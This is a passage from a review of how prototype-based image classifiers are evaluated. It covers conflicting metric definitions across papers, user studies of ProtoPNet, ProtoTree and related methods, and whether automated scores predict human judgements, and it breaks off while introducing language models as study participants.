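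The PRP highlights worked best on completeness for PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet and then ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues chart these results, like those for contrastivity and continuity, with some measures scaled to the highest value among the models. Adding another model could therefore change the values shown for the others, and a reader can't compare them with values from another paper.

### The same abbreviations for different quantities

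QuanProto takes some of its measures from the misalignment benchmark of Sacha and colleagues but renames them. It also uses two of the benchmark's abbreviations, PLC and PAC, for different measures.

| Quantity | Name in Sacha and colleagues | Name in QuanProto |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the highlighted box, from the overlap of old and new | PLC | VLC |
| Distance in cells between the old and new best match | – | PLC |
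| Relative change in the prototype's highest score | PAC | PSC |
| Relative change in the whole similarity map | – | PAC |

Suppose the best match in a photograph 224 pixels wide moves two cells (64 pixels) to the right, and a box 60 pixels wide moves with it. PLC as Sacha and colleagues measure it is 100%, because the old and new boxes don't overlap, while PLC as Schlinge and colleagues measure it is 2, because the match moved two cells.

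The two versions of PAC are easier to confuse because both are percentages. Suppose a similarity map has one cell with a score of 4 and 48 cells with a score of 1, and the alteration lowers the 4 to 3. The original PAC is the percentage drop in the highest score, which is 25%. The new PAC compares each cell's scores before and after the alteration. It divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 51/52, or about 2%. A reader who saw these two figures reported for two different models would think that the model with 2% was far more robust.

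The description of the new PAC also conflicts with its formula. According to the description, the measure ignores location, but the formula compares the maps cell by cell, so moving the same pattern one cell to the side would count as a change.

Sacha and colleagues and QuanProto both use the abbreviation PRC for rank change, but they define it differently. Sacha and colleagues count only prototypes of other species that overtake the original prototype, whereas QuanProto counts any prototype that does. If one woodpecker prototype overtakes another of the same species, only the QuanProto score changes.

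The image changes differ even more than the formulas. Sacha and colleagues use a 40-step search for the most damaging changes, while Schlinge and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Random changes partly cancel out, so a model could pass the noise test and still fail badly under the search. The search comes closer to showing whether the pixels outside the box can matter at all, though the noise is more like what a camera might produce.

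#### A change of direction

*ProtoMask* introduces a network that compares segments of each photograph with prototypes. The paper comes from the same research group as the earlier one and uses the same library, but its VLC measures the distance between the highlights of different prototypes, so a high value is good. PIP-Net has the best score, 86.8%. In the earlier paper, a VLC of 86.8% would mean that slight noise moved the highlight almost completely.

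Papers also disagree on whether the highlight should cover a large or small share of the bird. The earlier QuanProto paper treats a low share as better because a prototype should represent one part, while *ProtoMask* treats a high share as better. ProtoMask's own network ranks first by its own rule and last by QuanProto's, because its highlight covers 42.6% of the bird, compared with 10.1% for ProtoPNet, 5.0% for PIP-Net and 3.7% for ProtoPool.

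Much of that gap comes from cropping. The highlight is always 5% of the picture, so it can cover a smaller share of a bird that fills more of the picture. For ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, about 74% of the highlight falls on the bird. That area is 3.7% of the picture and 10.1% of the bird, so the bird must fill roughly 37% of the picture. The same calculation gives about 10% for uncropped photographs. The highlight can therefore cover at most about 14% of a cropped bird but half of an uncropped one. ProtoMask works on uncropped photographs, so it is fairer to compare its 42.6% with the 21.6% that ProtoPNet covers on uncropped photographs.

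### Averaging over parts

Schlinge and colleagues adapt the consistency score of Huang and colleagues. They count how often each part falls inside the highlighted box, normalise the counts and average them over all parts, whereas Huang and colleagues use the share for the best part.

They don't state how they normalise the counts. If the shares of the 15 parts add up to 100%, their mean is 6.7% for every prototype, so the score can't distinguish between prototypes. *ProtoMask* reports scores from 6.0% to 63.9% for this measure, so the library presumably normalises the counts differently. The natural alternative is to divide by the number of photographs, which makes the score the average number of parts inside the box, divided by 15.

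This version does reward wide boxes. A prototype whose box contains only the beak in every photograph scores 1/15, or 6.7%. A box around the whole bird scores close to 100%, missing only the parts that are hidden from view. The average also doesn't distinguish a prototype that consistently marks one part from one that switches between parts. If the box contains only the beak in half the photographs and only the tail in the other half, the score is still 6.7%.

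Schlinge and colleagues conclude from generally low scores that prototypes capture several parts instead of one. With this formula, a prototype that captures only one part would be just as likely to score low.

The figures in *ProtoMask* partly fit this reading. Without cropping, the bird is smaller and a highlight covers more of it. ProtoPNet's consistency rises from 47.1% to 63.9% and ProtoPool's from 31.3% to 54.5%, although both models become less accurate. PIP-Net's consistency falls slightly, from 48.3% to 45.6%, perhaps because more of its highlight lands on the background. The ProtoMask model doesn't fit, because its highlights cover more than two fifths of the bird, yet its consistency is only about 6%, which would mean less than one labelled part per box. *ProtoMask* attributes the low score to segments that vary from photograph to photograph, but variation alone wouldn't lower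 this average. Either the library calculates the score differently for ProtoMask or the printed formula is incomplete.

*ProtoMask* reports that ProtoPNet is more consistent than ProtoPool on cropped photographs, whereas Huang and colleagues rank ProtoPool higher. The two papers use different formulas, boxes and training, so the published figures aren't enough to tell which difference reversed the order.

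### One prototype, three verdicts

In an invented example, a prototype for a woodpecker's head is tested on ten photographs. Both part scores use the same box, so any difference between them comes from the formulas. The box contains the crown in nine photographs, the forehead in six, the nape in three, and no other part. After two retraining runs, the prototype's closest counterparts lie at distances of 0.6 and 0.8 from it, an average of 0.7.

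| Definition of consistency | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Largest share = 9/10 = 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8 | Consistent |
| Schlinge and colleagues, dividing by the number of photographs | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 15 = 0.12 | Poor |
| Monke and colleagues, applied to a single part-prototype | exp(−0.7) = 0.50 | Middling |

The first result helps someone who wants to know whether the prototype stands for a recognisable part. The second mostly reflects the small size of the box. The third helps someone who plans to retrain the model.

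A prototype that covers many parts can reverse the ranking. Suppose ten different parts each fall inside its box in seven of the ten photographs. No part reaches 0.8, so the prototype fails the first test. But its average is 10 × 0.7 / 15 = 0.47, almost four times that of the head prototype.

### What a paper needs to state

A score is comparable with one from another paper only if both papers give enough detail to show that they measured the same thing. That requires:

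- the full formula, including what it divides by, the scale of any distances, and whether a high value is good;
- which prototypes and photographs it covers, since Sacha and colleagues test the top prototype in each photograph, Schlinge and colleagues the top five, and Huang and colleagues every prototype on photographs of its own species;
- how the researchers drew the highlight, how large it is, and whether they cropped the photographs;
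- how they altered the images, how strongly, and whether they changed pixels at random or searched for harmful changes;
- the underlying network, the size of the grid and the training procedure;
- the variation between runs;
- the score of a simple reference, such as boxes placed at random on the bird.

Results for the same model can differ between papers even when both use the same library and formula. PIP-Net used 858 prototypes on CUB in the QuanProto paper and 1,029 in *ProtoMask*, with almost the same accuracy. The difference of 171 is more than twice the standard deviation in either paper, so even a gap well outside one paper's reported variation may not mean that one design is better.

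## What user studies have found

None of the scores described so far measures what a person gets from an explanation. User studies ask people directly, but they set different tasks:

| Task | What participants do | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | See one prediction with its explanation and decide whether it is right | They can tell right predictions from wrong ones |
| Distinction | See explanations for several classes and pick the right class | The right class comes with the most convincing explanation |
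| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output from the input and the explanation | They can follow the explanation to the model's answer |
| Counterfactual simulation | See an input, its output and the explanation, then predict the output for an altered input | They know what would change the model's answer |
| Similarity judgement | Decide whether a prototype and its match look alike | The model's idea of similarity fits theirs |
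| Odd one out | Find the one patch that does not belong with the others | The other patches share something recognisable |
| Rating | Say how clear or helpful the explanation is | They like it |

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 paid online workers, 50 in each. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map. For the prototype studies, they used bird images from CUB and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

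They also simplified what participants saw. For ProtoPNet, they showed ten prototypes next to the matching regions and left out the technical details. A full path through ProtoTree overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants saw most of the path already completed and decided only whether each of the last two prototypes was present or absent.

The table gives the results on birds. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last, which covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

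| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since people accepted correct predictions 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points.

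Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. They couldn't measure how much trust the explanations added, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, since the species names were hidden. Some of the acceptance may be a general tendency to say yes. In *AtomEx* (2026), which explains a classifier with scorecards, 30 people guessed whether the model would answer yes or no. They guessed yes for 64.9% of the photographs, although the model answered yes for only half. ProtoPNet's average acceptance rate, over right and wrong predictions, was similar at 63%.

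ProtoPNet is also likely to show convincing pictures when its prediction is wrong. It predicts the species whose prototypes match best, so the user sees good matches to the wrong species.

In the distinction task, ProtoPNet's users did much better than chance but worse than GradCAM's users. ProtoTree's users had to make two correct decisions in a row and did so 33.8% of the time, which corresponds to getting each decision right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34). They had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. The tree format probably wasn't the obstacle, because participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree.

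Kim and colleagues tested the distinction task on wrong predictions only with heat maps, and GradCAM's score fell to 26.4%. It therefore remains unknown whether prototypes would help people find the right species when the model's prediction is wrong. They also report forward simulation only for the heat maps. Nauta and Seifert cite 43% for ProtoTree from this work, but that figure matches a result for BagNet on everyday photographs.

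### Does this look like that?

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship.

In two user studies of ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people and the model judge similarity differently. This evidence is weak. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, presumably the ranks of the ten prototypes, and a correlation from ten points must be stronger than about ±0.63 to be significant. The researchers were also looking for a negative correlation, which makes sense if rank 1 is the best match, so the −0.52 may be a sign of partial agreement.

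Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, make several criticisms of this work:

- It covers only two part-prototype networks and one dataset.
- Fine-grained ratings are unreliable, because people differ in what they mean by each point on a scale.
- Grouping the prototypes by species and hiding their scores departs from how these networks decide.
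- The rectangles around patches can take in parts of the bird when the heat map underneath points to the background.

The objection to ratings affects the similarity results more than the distinction task, in which people simply chose one of four options.

Davoodi and colleagues ran three experiments, on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They tested six part-prototype networks, including SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet trained to have more distinct prototypes. They also tested ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts but doesn't classify images. They outlined the area where the heat map was strongest instead of drawing rectangles. Online workers compared two methods at a time, and in the version reported here they could also answer "both" or "none".

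| Method | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match similar | Model's class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The first column comes from 1,304 comparisons. Workers had to imagine someone pointing to the outlined region and saying, for example, that the picture shows a bird because of this part. A prototype passed if the region contained only parts that help identify the subject. This tests plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A patch on a bird's head would pass even if the network were responding to traces of JPEG compression there.

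The second column gives the results of 1,984 comparisons that tested the claim that "this looks like that". Workers saw the prototype that mattered most to a prediction and the region it matched. Even for TesNet, they judged fewer than half of these pairs similar. ProtoTree's prototypes are nearly always acceptable by themselves, but most of the regions they match don't look like them.

Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network can classify well with poorly matching prototypes because a photograph only has to be closer to the right class's prototype than to any other. They trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes, and it was about 88% accurate even though its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

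The similarity figures may be somewhat too low. The instructions told workers to select the more similar pair, even though "both" was an option, so workers may have passed over a decent match when it appeared next to a better one. To qualify, workers also had to answer seven trial comparisons exactly as the researchers expected. This excluded careless people, but also anyone who judged similarity differently from the researchers.

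In the version without the "both" and "none" options, TesNet again came first for similarity, chosen in 71.9% of its comparisons, but it was about even with ProtoPNet, at 49.6% to 50.4%. None of the newer designs clearly improved on ProtoPNet in this test.

#### Guessing the class and spotting the intruder

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues gave 15 people sets of prototypes and asked which of ten everyday classes, such as ambulance or toaster, each set came from. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with 10% for guessing. ProtoPNet has an advantage here because each of its prototypes, unlike ProtoTree's, belongs to a single class, and many show most of the object. The task tests whether the pictures identify a class, and people could do it without understanding anything about the network.

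The same people then judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were "totally useful", which apparently means that everyone said yes. These low rates of unanimous approval don't mean that most prototypes are useless. If each of 15 people independently had a 90% chance of approving a prototype, all 15 would approve it only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21).

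A third question, about redundancy, proved ambiguous. Participants often marked irrelevant prototypes as not redundant, so the answers did not separate distinct prototypes from irrelevant ones.

Nauta and Seifert recommend the odd-one-out test as a more objective check. Participants see several patches that strongly match one prototype and one patch that doesn't, and they try to pick out the one that doesn't. In the study they cite, Ghorbani and colleagues tested concepts from ACE this way, and 97% to 99% of the answers were correct. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% chose the most common word for it or a synonym.

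ACE does almost perfectly on the intruder test but came last for similarity in Davoodi and colleagues' experiment, where workers accepted only 31% of its pairs. The experiments used different images and networks, and their tasks differed in difficulty. People can find an intruder just by seeing that one patch differs more than the rest. Nauta and Seifert suspect that the test is too easy and suggest using weaker matches or an intruder that slightly resembles the prototype.

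### Predicting the model's answer

In Davoodi and colleagues' third experiment, workers saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with its match, its relative score and a number for its class, and guessed which class the model had chosen. Across 607 such explanations, they guessed correctly for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's predictions but only 48.8% of ProtoPool's.

The experiment tests whether people can follow the last step, from scores to a class. Its results don't show that people understood the pictures, because workers could answer by counting class numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes are labeled 17, anyone can guess class 17 without looking at the birds. Counting is much harder for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, because workers saw three class numbers next to each prototype.

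The researchers also used only photographs for which the model gave the same answer with its top ten prototypes as with all of them. This was true of most of ProtoPNet's predictions on birds but only 12% of ProtoPool's. Keeping 100 of the 202 prototypes raised ProtoPool's share to only 39%. Ten prototypes are therefore usually enough to reproduce a ProtoPNet prediction, although Soria and colleagues needed far more to guarantee one.

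#### Simulation with whole examples

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed simulation tests that prevent this kind of shortcut. They recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 responses. One model classified short film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw whole reviews or records as prototypes, along with the features that made the new case similar.

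The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one, so any improvement between the two rounds should come from the explanations. They never saw explanations for the altered versions, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which meant that someone who always gave the correct answer to the case, instead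 of predicting the model's answer, would score 50%.

Prototypes raised participants' accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 18 points. In the forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. Hase and Bansal suggest that the explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case they are judging. Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples.

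One case shows how a prototype can help. A reviewer dislikes a film but enjoys a funny moment or two, and the model classifies the review as positive. The nearest prototype is another grudging review, and the explanation marks "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two similar. An altered version of the first review keeps both words, which suggests that the prediction will stay the same, and it did. Five of the six answers from people with a prototype or a LIME explanation (a list of weighted words) were correct, up from three. In another case, the explanation showed a prototype without marking any words, so participants couldn't tell why the model treated the two reviews as similar.

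The gain from prototypes needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, testing five methods in four groupings of the data. The gain from prototypes and an 11-point gain for LIME on the income data were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons.

Nauta and Seifert call the result for prototypes promising, but it concerns whole examples of text and tables. Researchers still use counterfactual simulation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to the explanations that language models give. For part-prototypes, the equivalent test would be to show someone a photograph of a bird with its matching prototypes, change the colour of the bird's crown and ask them whether the model's predicted species will change.

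### Nearest neighbours and model errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with the simplest example-based explanation, the training images nearest to the input. Participants had to decide whether a classifier's predictions were right. On everyday photographs, heat maps were no more effective than nearest neighbours. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams of the AI and a person shown heat maps did worse than the AI alone. Nauta and Seifert add that AI experts did substantially better with nearest neighbours than with heat maps.

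This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' distinction task, in which participants did better with a heat map than with ProtoPNet. The kind of example may explain the difference. A whole photograph of a beagle shows at a glance what beagles look like, whereas a ProtoPNet user has to weigh ten small matches against one another.

Which neighbours people see also matters. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this on 98 native English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, from the digit and three training examples of the predicted class. One group saw the nearest neighbours, while the other saw examples chosen to resemble the class's typical form in the regions that matter most for recognising it.

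| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Time per prediction | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

When a model mistakes a badly written 4 for a 5, the nearest training examples of a 5 are likely to be odd ones that look like this 4, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Typical 5s make the mismatch obvious. The improvement was modest, about two more correct judgements out of 36. Every group saw examples, so the study can't show whether nearest neighbours help at all.

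Typical examples are also less faithful to the model in one respect, because they lie farther from the input than the neighbours the original method would retrieve. Ford and Keane's method makes the explanation more useful for catching errors by showing cases less similar to the one being explained.

### Two studies from 2026

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to create prototypes for an already trained classifier without access to its training data. Participants saw one explanation built from the classes that the network responded to most strongly and another built from random classes, and picked the one that fitted the photograph better. They were right 73% of the time on everyday photographs, where guessing would give 50%, and less often on birds. Two earlier methods scored 57% and 59%.

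The comparison between methods is hard to trust. The standard deviation reported for the 59% average is 0.15, but it would be about 0.49 if it were calculated from individual right-or-wrong answers. The other two methods' standard deviations, 0.44 and 0.50, are consistent with individual answers, so the three results were probably not all calculated the same way. Each participant judged only three everyday photographs and three birds, and the paper doesn't state how many people took part.

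Borycki and colleagues also asked participants which method best explained a decision. With 1 as the best possible rank, ProDG averaged 1.85, just ahead of InfoDisent at 1.95, while EPIC came last at 2.20. According to the paper's text, the 0.10 gap between ProDG and InfoDisent is significant but the 0.35 gap between ProDG and EPIC is not. The test applies the same threshold to every gap, so this can't be right, and the description is probably reversed. An earlier study by Borowski and colleagues, cited by Nauta and Seifert, also provides evidence against generated prototypes. In that study, natural images helped people predict a network's internal responses better than synthetic images did.

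*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested prototypes for a program that drives a simulated racing car. The prototypes are scenes that typify an action, such as accelerating. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes, and another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Everyone then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in the ten scenes from the familiar track and failed in the other ten, which contained new road types and red obstacles.

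The groups with and without prototypes gave similar ratings for familiar scenes. In unfamiliar scenes, the group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the other group's ratings were more accurate. The control group without explanations is a strength of the design, but Vamshi and Yang report no significance tests for the difference. Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so people could do well by distrusting anything that looked unlike the prototypes. Their accuracy could therefore reflect knowledge of what the car has experience with, which is useful but different from understanding how it chooses an action.

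These two studies add some evidence that people can get information from prototypes, but they don't change the overall conclusion. Neither tested the part-prototype networks that did poorly in earlier studies or showed that people can tell when a model gets a familiar-looking case wrong.

### Why liking, understanding and correct use come apart

In a large study by Jeyakumar and colleagues that Nauta and Seifert describe, participants preferred examples to other kinds of explanation for image classification. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants rated their own understanding after the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average across all four methods. The average fell to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

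Participants still wanted explanations, although in the same studies explanations had given them little help in spotting errors. To switch to a model without explanations, they required it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars.

Hase and Bansal looked for a direct link between ratings and performance. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the income data, prototypes got the lowest average rating of the five methods, 4.20, although they were the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test. Ratings of individual explanations didn't predict whether the person would answer correctly, but the data don't rule out a link. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 could be associated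 with anything from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise.

Ford and Keane similarly found that typical examples made people faster and more accurate but did not significantly change how helpful they found the explanations, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were. Ford and Keane see a possible benefit in this, since people caught more errors without gaining trust in a system they didn't fully understand.

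People's ratings of an explanation depend partly on whether the prediction is right. Both of Ford and Keane's groups rated explanations of right predictions at about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and those of wrong predictions at about 3.2. But an explanation that looks wrong because the prediction is wrong has worked as intended, so a researcher who chose the method with the highest ratings could end up with one that makes errors look reasonable.

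Understanding one step of an explanation also doesn't mean understanding the others. A person may recognise the bird's head in a prototype, see no likeness to the image region it matched, and still guess the predicted species by counting class labels. To catch an error, the person also needs to know what a good match for that species would look like.

### Who took part

Most participants in these studies knew little about the subject of the images. Kim and colleagues chose birds partly for that reason, since someone who already knows the species doesn't need the explanation. The results may therefore not apply to specialists. An ornithologist could reject a match because the stripe above the eye is the wrong colour, a difference a beginner would miss. Specialists might also be harder to help, since they already know most of what the prototypes show. Kim and colleagues propose running tests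 with bird experts next.

Small samples also limit the comparisons. With 50 participants, ProtoPNet's 54.5% in the distinction task has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to establish that it did worse than GradCAM but not that it did better than BagNet. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues had 15 participants, enough to detect a large difference, such as 98% against 55%, but not a small one.

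Cost is rarely the reason user studies have small samples. One of Kim and colleagues' 50-person studies cost $70, and they consider the time and skill needed to design a study a greater obstacle than money. They published their materials so that others could reuse them.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) used a more realistic task. It added misleading patches to the training photographs and asked users to remove the prototypes that contained these patches. Of the network's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed one. As with the artificial datasets, the right answer is known, and the task resembles the work of a developer finding a model's faults before anyone uses it.

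## How well automated scores predict human results

Researchers could use an automated score in place of a user study in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

- Filtering means using the score to remove poor explanations before a user study. It requires only that explanations with low scores reliably fail with people.
- Ranking means using the score to put methods in the order that a user study would. It requires the score to separate good explanations from slightly better ones.
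- Replacement means dropping the user study. It requires correct rankings on new methods, datasets and tasks, and also a way to tell whether the best method is good enough.

An automated score can rank methods correctly and still not replace a human study, because a ranking doesn't show how well each method did with people. In experiments by Davoodi and colleagues, TesNet came first for similarity between prototypes and their matches, but workers judged only 43% of its pairs similar.

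This doesn't apply to correctness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, users can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A correctness score that disagrees with users' judgments may still be right.

### What researchers claim for their scores

Huang and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues' tests require too much human interaction and give subjective results. The objection about subjectivity applies more to ratings than to tasks with a correct answer, such as picking the right species out of four.

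Monke and colleagues want researchers to improve explanations with metrics before testing them on users. They say ProtoScore helps to select explanations for user studies "without replacing them", but also that metrics may replace qualitative assessments once researchers understand human interpretability better. Their experiments had no participants, so they tested neither claim.

Nauta and Seifert suggest complementing automated purity scores with user studies or visual inspection. Davoodi and colleagues also consider automatic metrics useful but not a substitute for human evaluation.

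*Personalized Interpretability* filtered prototypes before showing them to people. For each of three datasets (birds, cars and pets), its method selected the ten prototypes whose groups of patches differed most from one another. Eighteen people per dataset then checked whether these prototypes were inconsistent and chose how to split them. This saved participants from looking through every prototype, but because they saw only the selected ones, the study can't show how many inconsistent prototypes the filter missed.

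### Heat maps that find the object

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether common scores for heat maps predict how accurately people judge a classifier's predictions when using the maps. For 150 correctly classified everyday photographs and 150 of dogs, they measured how well each heat map agreed with a box that people had drawn around the object. They then correlated three such scores with users' accuracy.

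The highest correlations were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22, all for GradCAM on everyday photographs. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in users' accuracy. The correlations for GradCAM on photographs of dogs, and for a second heat-map method on both datasets, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

One reason for the weak correlation is that people often judged the prediction correctly even when the heat map missed the object, since they could recognise the object without it. Noise may be another reason. The design guaranteed only two users for each combination of image and explanation, and an accuracy based on so few answers is unlikely to correlate strongly with any score. The result is still a reason for caution about part-prototype scores, which also measure whether a highlight lands on something that people have labelled.

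### Counterfactuals and their metrics

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on counterfactual examples in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They used three tabular datasets, with a model predicting whether a mushroom was edible, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Their generator searches for counterfactuals close to prototypes of the desired class.

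They selected 85 counterfactuals and showed each of 167 participants 12 of them, so that about 24 people rated each one. Participants answered five questions, on whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions tended to go together, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score. They compared the ratings with seven metrics:

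| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to one model, multiplied by that from a second model |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
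| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features belongs to features that changed |

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (0.31). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The results conflicted across datasets. On the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. On the obesity dataset, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52. On the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant. Someone who had checked diversity only on mushrooms would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about obesity.

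Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This inference depends on the direction of the rating scale, which ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". They do not mention reversing it. If they used the original numbers, a negative correlation with sparsity would mean that people preferred more changes. The main conclusion does not depend on the scale's direction, because the correlations would have the same strength either way.

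#### Why more metrics did not help

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether several weak metrics could predict ratings well together. They tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model, and measured success by R² on counterfactuals left out of training. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse than that.

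The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five models. Predictions were better than average in the paper's example, satisfaction ratings for heart disease. There, random forests reached an R² of 0.33 with the best combination of three metrics and did worse with more than four. Even 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts.

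Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the metrics don't complement one another and don't capture what matters to people. Another possible explanation is the small amount of data. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, so a model with seven metrics learned from just 20 to 24 examples at a time. With so few examples, adding metrics can make predictions worse even if each metric contains some real information. By the paper's calculation, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. It therefore shows that none of these metrics is a close substitute for people's ratings in general, but it doesn't rule out modest relationships.

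#### What carries over to prototypes

The individual correlations don't apply to prototypes, because comparing a bird's head with a prototype doesn't involve counting changed features. The variation between datasets is more relevant, because researchers can compute most part-based scores only on the bird dataset CUB, and even a strong correlation with human results there might not hold for cars or mammograms.

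The study also asked people to rate the explanations but did not test how well they could use them. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between ratings and performance, so a metric that fails to predict ratings might still predict performance.

### Scores that do agree with people

Some automated scores match human results much better. They apply to single units inside vision networks, which researchers often explain by showing images that strongly activate them. This is similar to showing a prototype's best matches.

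*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) released more than 130,000 human responses to explanations of 767 units in nine networks, so that others could develop automated measures. In this data, two simple candidate measures, the local contrast of a unit's activation map and how rarely the unit activates, had no meaningful relation to how well people understood the unit.

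A later score, introduced in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), needs no human evaluation and correlates well with the existing human data. It also reproduces the human ranking of the networks, according to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. This is good evidence that automated ranking is possible for unit explanations. The 130,000 human responses made it possible to check the score, but prototype researchers have no comparable dataset.

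*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared computed measures of the clarity, similarity and ambiguity of sets of example images with the results of user studies. The measures often outperformed the participants, which suggests, according to the paper, that computation can be more reliable than people. This makes the measures better for describing the images, but not necessarily for predicting what users will understand. For example, if a measure correctly detects two concepts in a set of patches but most people see only one, it won't predict what most people understand from the patches.

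*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) trained a reward model to predict human ratings of ProtoPNet's prototypes, which people scored from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. The predicted ratings are used to improve the prototypes, so, like any score used in training, they are then weaker evidence that an explanation is good.

### Language models as participants

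Another option is to run the user study with a language model in place of the participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models that can read text and images, using adaptations of five published studies. They ask only whether a model ranks the explanations in the same order as people do, and don't expect it to give the same answers.

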